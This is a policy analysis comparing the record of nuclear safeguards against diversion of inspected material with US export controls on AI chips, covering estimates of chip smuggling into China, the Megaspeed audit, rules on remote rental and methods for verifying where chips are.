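Iran has not left the NPT, though Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate about leaving. According to *Fars* (2026), an article in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета, the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, Ebrahim Azizi, was reported on 23 November as saying that parliament could quickly pass a withdrawal law once the leadership decided to leave. If Iran chose to build a bomb, its remaining work would include the last stage of enrichment, turning the gas into metal and making a working device. The known plants that could do the enrichment are wrecked, except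 the one at Isfahan, which Iran declared the day before the war and which worries the IAEA. The agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains any nuclear material, and Iran has not handed over the design.

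## What the nuclear cases show together

Apart from the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognizes, five countries have built nuclear weapons: India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa. On the public evidence, none of them made its first weapons from supplied material that inspectors were checking. But two of the countries that tried to build weapons and stopped, Iraq and Taiwan, planned to use inspected fuel.

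The table sorts the countries by the main source of the weapons material they made or planned to make. Iraq appears twice because its 1990 crash program and its older secret program used different sources.

| Country | Source | Material made or planned | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq (1990 plan) | Supplied and inspected | HEU in Soviet and French reactor fuel | Bombing stopped it before any extraction |
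| Taiwan | Supplied and inspected | Plutonium from a Canadian reactor | Closed under US pressure in 1988 |
| South Korea | Supplied and inspected | Plutonium, using an imported reprocessing plant that never arrived | Dropped under foreign pressure in the 1970s |
| Romania | Supplied and inspected | Plutonium from research-reactor fuel | About 0.1 g |
| India | Supplied but uninspected | Plutonium from CIRUS | Explosion in 1974 |
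| Israel | Supplied but uninspected | Plutonium from Dimona | First devices in 1967 |
| Libya | Supplied but uninspected | HEU from centrifuges bought from Khan's network | Gave up in 2003 without making any |
| Syria | Supplied but uninspected | Plutonium from a secret reactor, reportedly built with North Korean help | Israel bombed the reactor in 2007 |
| Pakistan | Home-built, with stolen designs | HEU from Kahuta, later plutonium from Khushab | Tests in 1998 |
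| North Korea | Home-built | Plutonium from its own reactor at Yongbyon | Test in 2006 |
| South Africa | Home-built | HEU from its own enrichment plant | Built six weapons, then dismantled them |
| Iraq (main program) | Home-built, with foreign parts | HEU from magnetic separators and centrifuges | A few grams |
| Iran | Home-built, with bought designs | HEU at up to 60 percent, made under inspection | No known weapon |
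| Argentina | Home-built | Enriched uranium from an uninspected plant | No weapon |
| Brazil | Home-built | Enriched uranium from uninspected military centrifuges | No weapon |

According to Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, South Africa used its nuclear power program to justify the enrichment plant. South Africa had not yet joined the NPT, so the plant was not inspected and the country had no duty to report it. Libya and Syria were NPT members but did not declare their plants. Scholars still disagree about whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb. Miller lists 17 countries that have pursued nuclear weapons since 1954. The table omits four of them (Australia, China, Egypt and France) and adds Romania, which he classes as having only explored the option.

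### How the answer depends on definitions

On the strictest reading, diversion means that a state removed at least one significant quantity of inspected material, and nobody has proved a case of that. If it doesn't matter who took the material, the Plumbat cargo counts. Ordinary uranium oxide is about 85 percent uranium, so 200 tons would have contained roughly 1,200 kg of uranium-235, or 16 significant quantities at 75 kg each.

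Counting misuse and unreported experiments adds Iraq, Iran, Romania and South Korea. Their experiments involved about 7 grams of plutonium in total, less than a thousandth of a significant quantity. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment knew of violations at declared plants only in Iraq, North Korea and Romania. The South Korean and Iranian experiments came to light later.

A supplier deciding how far to trust inspection should give more weight to Iraq's and Taiwan's plans than to the 7 grams. A war stopped Iraq's plans, and a CIA source exposed Taiwan's.

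The word "supplied" is just as ambiguous. If it covers designs and components as well as whole plants, Pakistan and Iran no longer count as home-built programs, which leaves only North Korea and South Africa as countries that built weapons largely from their own plants. If "inspected" covers any material supplied under a contract with a right to inspect, Israel's use of Norwegian heavy water becomes a plain diversion, and the claim fails for one of the five countries that built weapons. The claim therefore holds best in the narrow form that states have very rarely completed a diversion of material that inspectors were actually checking.

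### Why governments spared inspected material

Fear of being caught is part of the explanation, and it doesn't require very good inspectors. The IAEA aims for a 90 percent chance of detecting a diversion, but the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that much lower odds, such as 50 or even 10 percent, might still deter. The best evidence for deterrence is that some governments went to considerable expense to avoid inspected material, as Pakistan did at Khushab. Deterrence failed with Iraq in 1990 because the government had little left to lose.

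Buyers also feared losing their suppliers. In the late 1940s Sweden designed its power program so that it could yield weapons plutonium as a byproduct. Miller describes how this backfired because the reactors used American heavy water, and military use would have gone against the spirit of the agreement with Washington. By 1963 Swedish officials had also concluded that reactors burning American enriched uranium made more financial sense, and those came with inspections. The United States was keeping that fuel cheap partly to encourage such choices. At a meeting in 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials present said Taiwan had to accept American demands because it expected to get half its electricity from nuclear plants and the United States controlled the fuel.

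In many countries, though, the inspected material was a poor starting point for a weapon. Israel's reactor at Soreq was too small, and Iran had no known plant to reprocess fuel from Bushehr. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that most civil nuclear material needs further processing before it can be used in a weapon, and that a commercial plant would have to run uneconomically to make good weapons material. A state with a better option would not divert such supplies even if no one inspected them.

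Most customers didn't want a bomb. Miller counts 28 countries that built or inherited power reactors between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued weapons, among them Canada, Finland, Japan and Spain. These countries account for a large part of the world's inspection record. In the mid-1990s the IAEA was spending much of its safeguards budget in Canada, Germany and Japan. Years of clean results in those three countries are weak evidence of whether inspection would restrain a government that wanted weapons.

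### How many diversions inspectors could have missed

The remaining possibility is that diversions happened and nobody noticed. A short calculation shows how much a clean record can rule out. Let p be the chance that a state diverts material from a given reactor in a given year, and d the chance that inspectors detect it. If every reactor-year is independent, the chance of detecting nothing in n reactor-years is:

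(1 − p·d)^n ≈ e^(−n·p·d)

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. That happens when n·p·d is about 3, so:

upper bound on p ≈ 3 / (n·d)

For 1,000 reactor-years without a detection, the upper bound on the diversion rate is 0.3 percent a year if inspectors catch every diversion, 0.6 percent if they catch half, and 3 percent if they catch one in ten. The same clean record is therefore compatible with as many as 3, 6 or 30 diversions. Over a reactor's life of 30 years, even 0.3 percent a year comes to about a 9 percent chance of at least one diversion, and 0.6 percent comes to about 17 percent.

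These bounds are still too reassuring, because reactor-years are not independent trials. A government's decision whether to divert covers all its reactors and may last for decades. Forty years without a diversion at a reactor in Finland are therefore closer to one observation than to forty. All fourteen countries in the table had at least one imported reactor under inspection at some point. If each country is a single trial and none completed a diversion, the upper bound is 3/14, or about 20 percent per country, even with perfect detection.

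The risk also varies over time. Iraq left its fuel alone for years, then within weeks of invading Kuwait ordered its scientists to seize it. A government can choose the time and plant where inspections are weakest, so an average detection rate overstates the chance of catching one that chooses carefully. At KANUPP, there were at least two years when the IAEA could not rule out diversion.

The limited evidence suggests that d depended on the amount of material involved. Routine inspections detected none of the small experiments in Iraq, Iran, Romania and South Korea at the time, so d was close to zero for gram quantities. But a state that took dozens of fuel assemblies from a research reactor would almost certainly have been caught at the next inspection, and Iraq planned on that assumption.

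In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no known major failure of nuclear inspection where the IAEA had both comprehensive safeguards and the Additional Protocol. Comprehensive safeguards alone had repeatedly missed undeclared plants, especially before the 1990s. The improvement is probably real, because the protocol addresses the weakness that Iraq exposed. But Baker knew of at most a few serious attempts to cheat the stronger system, so its reliability remains very uncertain.

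### Detection limits at large fuel plants

Measurement error matters most at large reprocessing plants, which handle tons of plutonium as liquids and powders. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the IAEA's former formula for the smallest loss that the accounts could reliably reveal:

smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative measurement error × plutonium handled between stocktakings

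The factor of 3.29 allows for a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 5 percent chance of missing a real loss. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) applies the formula to a plant that reprocesses 800 tons of used fuel a year with a measurement error of 1 percent. The smallest loss that could be detected there with 95 percent probability is 246 kg of plutonium, or more than 30 significant quantities. By the same arithmetic, removing 8 kg over the year would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 percent to about 6 percent.

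Kuperman and colleagues also collected cases in which the accounts of real plants went badly wrong:

- At a plutonium fuel factory at Tokai in Japan, 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994. Most of it had stuck to the equipment. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and in late 1996 the gap was still nearly 10 kg.
- At the Tokai reprocessing plant, Japan admitted in 2003 to a cumulative shortfall of 206 kg. It later attributed 147 kg of that to waste, fuel cladding and radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained.
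- At Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant, a pipe leaked for eight months before the accounts gave any sign of it. The spilled liquid contained about 190 kg of plutonium.
- At Cadarache in France, the operator of a closed fuel factory expected to find about 8 kg of plutonium left in its equipment. Workers had already recovered 22 kg when officials raised the forecast to 39 kg.

None of these cases is evidence of diversion, and most of the Japanese and French material was still in the plants or their waste. But for months or years nobody could have ruled diversion out, even though these countries cooperate with inspectors and can afford the best equipment. Euratom was responsible for safeguards at Thorp and Cadarache, and it did no better than the operators.

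The Office of Technology Assessment responded to part of this criticism by noting that measurement errors go both ways, and a thief can't know in advance which way. If a state takes 80 kg and the error is also 80 kg, the error could hide the theft completely, but it could equally make the apparent loss 160 kg. Seals, cameras and checks of a plant's design add to the risk of being caught, though it is hard to say by how much. This is a good argument against stealing 80 kg in a year, but it does much less to deter a state that needs only 8 kg, because a theft that small hardly changes the apparent loss.

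Time is a separate problem. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, compared the IAEA's own estimates of how fast a well-prepared state could make weapon parts with the agency's targets for noticing a loss:

| Material | Time to make weapon parts | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Plutonium or HEU in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
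| Plutonium or HEU in used fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

For the most dangerous materials, a state could have its weapon parts before the IAEA was due to notice anything. The shortest estimate of the time needed to make the parts is realistic, since Cochran calculated that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in July 1945. The IAEA's one-month target for detection is also looser than the two to three weeks it aimed for in 1983. Even prompt detection might not help, because the IAEA's board and the UN Security Council would need time to respond. Cochran therefore wanted to bar states without nuclear weapons from having enrichment or reprocessing plants.

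The limits of plutonium accounting probably explain little of the clean record so far. None of the fourteen countries had a commercial reprocessing plant on the scale of the 800-ton example. Most of their inspected imports were reactors and fuel, which inspectors can account for much more exactly. The limits would become a serious problem if large reprocessing plants spread to countries that wanted weapons.

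### Whether civil assistance spreads weapons

Even if inspections worked perfectly, nuclear exports could still spread weapons by training people and leading governments to consider building them. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries receiving civil nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons and to acquire them, even when the help looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann concluded that no assistance is "proliferation-proof". Another political scientist, Matthew Kroenig, linked the risk more narrowly to exports of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs.

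Miller disagreed about power reactors. He used about 6,200 yearly observations of countries from 1954 to 2000 to measure how often a country without a weapons program started one. The yearly rate was 0.17 percent in countries with a working power reactor and 0.25 percent in the others. When he also counted reactors under construction, the rate was higher in countries with reactors, at 0.51 percent compared with 0.20 percent in the others.

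He then ran nine statistical models, using three measures of a nuclear power program and different sets of controls for wealth, industry and politics. In seven of them, power programs were associated with slightly lower odds of pursuing weapons, but none of the nine associations was statistically significant. In one of the other two models, the odds were 40 percent higher for countries with power programs and about seven times as high for countries with an industrial base.

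These findings rest on very few events. Miller's percentages represent about 15 new weapons programs. Only one began in a country with a working power reactor, Argentina, which may never have wanted a bomb. His comparison of success rates is just as sensitive to individual cases. Four of nine countries with power programs got the bomb, compared with three of eight without. If North Korea is counted as having had a power program, the figures become five of ten and two of seven. Miller acknowledges the limited statistical power but argues that a strong effect should still have shown up.

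Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann's wider category includes research reactors, which Miller left out. Those reactors contributed most to the weapons programs in the cases here. CIRUS, Dimona and Taiwan's Canadian reactor were all research reactors, at least officially. Fuhrmann's finding may not show that cooperation agreements lead to weapons programs, because a government that already wants weapons has good reason to sign them. Suppliers would most like to know the effect of inspection, but neither result isolates it.

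### Kemp's case against supply controls

Centrifuges may make the argument about inspected exports less important. R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer and former State Department adviser, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) that nearly any state could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that suppliers can control. He drew on the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries and on declassified American and British studies. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. MIT News reports that he found today's nonproliferation policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programs.

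The plants are also small. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan 2025) quotes a passage from Kemp's article describing a plant that could make a bomb's worth of uranium a year, fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. Kemp thought it might cost as little as $20 million. Cochran cites a similar estimate of about 500 square meters and less than 100 kilowatts. Feeding such a plant with diverted reactor fuel at 4 percent enrichment could cut the enrichment work needed by more than 80 percent. That would make an inspected stock of ordinary fuel worth diverting, which it seldom was in the older cases.

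The countries that wanted weapons give some reason to doubt that any state can easily design a centrifuge alone. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, trace the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Iraq bought German drawings. All five got designs from abroad, and even then Pakistan took about nine years and Libya never made any HEU. Kemp could fairly reply that these countries bought designs because sellers were available, and that closing the market would only push the next country to do its own engineering. His argument is strongest as a forecast, because up to the 1990s supply controls and inspections did slow governments down, even if they could not stop a determined one.

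### What displacement was worth

Some governments spent a great deal on other routes to a weapon instead of diverting inspected supplies. Iraq spent billions of dollars on secret enrichment and got a few grams of weapon-usable material, while the inspected fuel it already had at Tuwaitha contained most of the material needed for a bomb. Iraq turned to secret enrichment partly because of inspections and partly because of Israel's attack on Osirak.

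Pakistan's delay is easier to estimate. New Labs was nearly complete in 1980 and could have extracted more than a significant quantity of plutonium a year from KANUPP's fuel. At the rate reported in 1984, Kahuta would not have made its first significant quantity of HEU until about 1986. Assuming New Labs would have worked as planned, inspection at KANUPP and the American threats that depended on it delayed Pakistan by roughly four years.

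Israel lost almost nothing, because about fifteen months after asking Washington for a reactor, it signed a deal with France for a larger one with no inspections. When another supplier will sell on easier terms, demanding inspections can leave everyone except the buyer worse off.

Delaying a weapons program is useful only if circumstances change in the meantime. Miller doubts that American sanctions have often forced a government to give up a program, but thinks that delay leaves time for a change of leadership, improved regional security or a better offer from abroad. Argentina, Brazil and Libya all stopped before they had a weapon. South Africa gave up its weapons after building them, so not every reversal results from delay.

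Displacement also affects what outsiders can see, and their record of detecting secret programs is worse than defenders of safeguards suggest. A large secret program needs imports, buildings and people that can give it away, but analysts tend to watch the reactors they know about. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons program in Iraq and thought Iraq could have a bomb by the 1990s only if it bought a foreign reactor. American intelligence spotted North Korea's reactor in 1982, two years after construction began, but did not recognize until 1984 that it was well suited to making plutonium.

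Miller tested this pattern with 60 declassified American assessments of countries that were pursuing weapons. Analysts underestimated the program in 51.5 percent of the assessments of countries without a power reactor working or under construction, and in 14.8 percent of the assessments of countries with one. They overestimated it in 15.2 percent of the first group and 48.1 percent of the second. Visible nuclear activity seems to have made analysts more suspicious without making them much more accurate, though the declassified papers may not be a fair sample. Still, a state that leaves the inspected route altogether appears more likely to be overlooked.

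Detecting a weapons program did not guarantee that it would be stopped, either. American analysts knew about Pakistan's enrichment work years before it succeeded. The United States imposed sanctions on both Pakistan and India in the late 1970s but, according to Miller, waived them when other foreign-policy goals seemed more pressing.

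## Exported AI chips: smuggling, renting and domestic production

The United States first tried to control advanced AI chips the way it had first tried to control nuclear technology, by refusing to sell. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a license to send the most capable chips to China. Companies in Singapore, Malaysia and many other countries could still buy the same chips without a license, provided they did not pass them on to China, but no one was responsible for counting the chips after they were sold. Chinese companies have since smuggled some of these chips into China, rented others that stayed abroad, and bought chips made in China.

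### Rules that kept changing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, describes their aim as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can use to build leading AI models for military and civilian purposes. Most of the chips at issue come from one American company, Nvidia. The main changes were these:

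| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licenses for advanced chips going to China |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens and widens the controls |
| December 2024 | BIS adds controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules |
| July 2025 | Washington lifts the H20 restriction, and China then restricts H20 imports itself |
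| December 2025 | Washington allows sales of the H200, a stronger chip |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and requires licenses for five more countries |

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have replaced this patchwork with a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

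Legal sales of the H200, the best chip permitted for export to China, have been small. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) set out a new policy for reviewing license applications, but *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November 2026. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

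American law still applied to a chip after its sale to a third country, because passing it on to China also required a license, but this rule was hard to enforce. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was still urging BIS to make sellers report re-exports and changes of ownership. Its report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers had probably made $140 million from just three reported cases, while BIS had $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

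Nvidia made some checks of its own. In one case, a broker arranged a $120 million order of servers containing 2,400 H100 chips for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff to confirm that the equipment was properly installed. Researchers now count the chips as smuggled. A visit during installation can't show where the chips go later, just as Norway's one inspection of its heavy water couldn't show what Israel would do with it.

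The order works out to $50,000 a chip, roughly twice what legal buyers paid for the same model, which also explains why people take the risk.

### How many chips smugglers moved

*Diversion and resale*, published by the research group Epoch AI in April 2026, gives the most detailed estimate of how much computing power was smuggled into China through 2025. It puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100 chip, measured in 8-bit operations per second. The middle figure would be about a third of all the computing power in China, and the top of the range would be more than half.

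Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first listed the chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or left legitimate supply chains in 2024 and 2025. The list includes about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, mostly from two cases. Most of these allegations have not been proven in court, and some of the chips may not have reached China, so Epoch AI lowered the figures. It then raised them to account for undetected smuggling.

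The second adjustment, for undetected smuggling, matters far more. Suppose 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. The true total would be 800,000 if authorities and reporters had detected 25 percent of all smuggling, 2 million if they had detected 10 percent, and 250,000 if they had detected 80 percent. Epoch AI used a middle value of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, guided partly by how often investigators catch tax evasion and corporate fraud. Those comparisons are loose, and nobody has measured the detection rate for chips.

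The other method was based on sales of smuggled chips inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a middle estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the list of cases.

The closeness of the two estimates is only partly reassuring, because both rely partly on the same news reports and perhaps on some of the same chips. The combined figure of 660,000 also depends on how the estimates were combined. Epoch AI gave more weight to the one based on the list of cases, but the combined figure is closer to the other because averaging two lopsided distributions raises the median. Averaging also narrows the range.

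CNAS had earlier estimated smuggling for 2024 alone. In the table, the figures in brackets are 90 percent ranges.

| | CNAS | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| The same in H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents smuggled in 2025 | No estimate | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |

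The estimates differ more in H100-equivalents than in chips because Epoch AI assumed that fewer of the chips were old A100s. They are not independent, because Epoch AI based its market estimate on the CNAS model. As separate evidence of a large trade, CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it considered the sellers' figures unreliable.

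The largest case on Epoch AI's list concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse several employees of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China. The indictment traces $510 million of servers to China in April and May 2025. The reported buyer was a company in Bangkok. Grunewald, who also worked on the CNAS estimate, finds this suspicious because running that many servers would take more than 100 megawatts, and all the data centers in Thailand together have only a few hundred. Electricity had raised similar suspicions about Tarmiya in Iraq.

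### The Megaspeed count

The second-largest case on the list is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore that bought Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. From 2023 to November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, and this audit is the closest thing so far to a nuclear-style inventory of exported chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 of the chips but could not find the other 50,000.

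Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one". Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in the warehouses. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers, according to Grunewald. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

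Like a gap in a nuclear plant's accounts, the audit does not prove diversion. The later count does not clearly settle the matter either, because Nvidia was checking one of its own largest customers in the region and has published nothing that would let an outsider repeat the count. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had learned at some point that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips. An inspector with a right of access could have insisted on examining them.

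Nvidia says it put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025. Bloomberg found that the company still imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cutoff (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Megaspeed reportedly bought from a server maker as well as from Nvidia, so ending direct sales might not have stopped deliveries.

The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), and the company has announced its own inventory audit. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, which would hold about 7,300 chips at the usual eight per server.

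Epoch AI counts the missing Megaspeed chips as 111,000 H100-equivalents, about two-fifths of the total across its listed cases, though its model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. If Nvidia did find them all, the national estimate should come down, but it would not collapse, because the market evidence inside China does not depend on Megaspeed.

Nvidia no longer denies that its chips are smuggled. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, but at the hearing he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

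### Who the buyers were

Most of the known demand is commercial. The buyers and renters in these cases include an appliance maker, internet companies and AI developers. Financing documents suggest that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

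Smugglers hide the trade from the United States, but much less from the Chinese government. Selling these chips inside China is legal, and sellers advertise them openly. Beijing has tolerated that market while restricting imports of the legal H20. This looks more like an effort to promote China's own chip industry than to hide a weapons-style program, although the market would also serve a hidden program.

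Some evidence links the chip trade to the Chinese state. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reports that universities under American trade restrictions bought the chips. US officials say that a Megaspeed executive had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Neither account establishes that the Chinese government organized the smuggling, or that the chips went to a covert AI program. The public evidence shows a large illegal export trade whose customers mostly wanted to build and sell AI products.

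### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without moving them across a border. For example, it can rent a data center in Malaysia, send its data and programs over the internet, and get back a trained model. Counting the chips would not detect this, because none would be missing.

Renting chips remotely was generally legal until November 2026 because BIS's export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. BIS gave that interpretation in January 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein. The law restricted shipments of equipment and transfers of software and technology, and a customer who rented time on someone else's machine received none of these. The owner of the chips and its ultimate parent company had to be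 based outside China. There was some doubt about whether Megaspeed met this condition, because its directors were reportedly mostly in China and its Malaysian business had reportedly served as collateral for a loan from Alibaba.

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips probably supply almost half of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's figures, which exclude rented chips, imply that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a third of them smuggled. For both estimates to hold, rented chips would have to add several hundred thousand H100-equivalents. This figure is rough because the two estimates cover different dates.

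A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of this route. BIS (2026) said the rule aligned its treatment of remote access with the existing controls on physical shipments. An exporter now needs a license to ship chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the companies are based elsewhere but their ultimate parent is based in one of those countries.

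The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and multiplying 1,980 by 8 bits gives about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of what Megaspeed imported. It would cover any data center where a Chinese company was training a leading model. It applies to each data center, or group of linked data centers, rather than to the total computing power a customer rents.

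The rule also applies after a chip is sold. If a data center later takes on Chinese customers and exceeds the threshold, the transfer to that new use needs a license even if the original sale did not. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or risk losing future supplies. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal could be challenged.

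Exporters now need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which BIS named because of the risk of diversion. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt, though the exporter has to report the sales. When an exporter applies for a license, BIS can ask who the buyer is and what the chips are for, and it can attach conditions. But the rule on remote access depends on what the exporter knows, and no inspectorate checks whether a data center's list of customers is accurate.

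For the supplier, the advantage of a rented chip over a smuggled one is that the owner can cut off the customer's access. The customer then keeps the models it has already trained but can no longer use the hardware.

### Chips made in China

The amount of computing power China has produced domestically is hard to estimate. Epoch AI's figures imply that legal imports and domestic production together supplied a little over 1.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Legal H20s accounted for about 220,000 of that, and Nvidia chips bought before the controls tightened made up some of the rest, so Chinese designs supplied less than about 900,000. Some of these Chinese-designed chips were made abroad. Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, had some of its Ascend chips made by SMIC in China and others by TSMC in Taiwan, and the United States has investigated TSMC over the chips it made.

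Official American estimates of Chinese output have been low. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that he expected Huawei to make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's main chip then, the Ascend 910C, had roughly 80 percent of the H100's rated speed, so its output would equal at most 160,000 H100-equivalents, a third of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in that year. Kessler was defending the controls his agency runs, and some independent analysts expected Huawei to make considerably more.

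Huawei said in September 2025 that its next chip, the Ascend 950, would arrive in 2026 and perform a quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, about half as many as an H100. Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by connecting hundreds of them into one system, which uses more electricity. Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips.

Buyers care about more than a chip's rated speed. CNAS reported that of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 whose training hardware was known, only 2 had been trained on Chinese chips. Nvidia's chips were faster and easier to get in quantity, and developers had been using its software for years.

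Manufacturing is the main limit on Chinese output. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the fine patterns on a chip, and China's factories cannot buy them. SMIC has to use older machines and repeat some steps, which is slower and spoils more chips. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. A few foreign companies make most of this memory, and in December 2024 BIS restricted exports of it and of more kinds of chipmaking equipment.

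Those controls still allow substantial sales. ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving allied governments 150 days to adopt similar rules. Negotiators have softened the bill by replacing a complete ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for American permission. These machines need regular maintenance and parts, so the seller keeps some influence long after delivery.

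BIS has also tried to stop Chinese designers from using foreign factories under another company's name. It presumes that an advanced chip from a designer it has not approved is meant for a data center, and therefore needs a license, unless the factory can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule gives factories fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification could answer the question that Nvidia's audit left open. One method sends a message over the internet from a trusted server to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

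greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and a signal must travel to the chip and back, so each millisecond between request and reply allows for at most 150 km of distance. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore contacts a chip that the owner says is in a nearby Malaysian data center. The closest part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km and cannot be in China.

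The owner can delay a reply but can't speed one up, so a chip can't seem closer than it is. The reply must come from the chip itself, so each chip needs a secret key to sign its answers, and the method fails if someone extracts the key. A slow reply proves little, because ordinary internet traffic also causes delays. For a chip in Hanoi, less than 200 km from the Chinese border, timing could rule out China only if the servers were very close and the connection very fast.

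If a chip stops responding, it may have broken, lost its connection or been moved to China, and someone has to visit to find out which.

Physical inspectors can compare serial numbers in a data center with the exporter's sales records. They don't need to check every chip to catch a large diversion. If a fraction f of the chips has gone and inspectors ask to see n chips chosen at random from the sales records, the chance of finding at least one missing is:

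1 − (1 − f)^n

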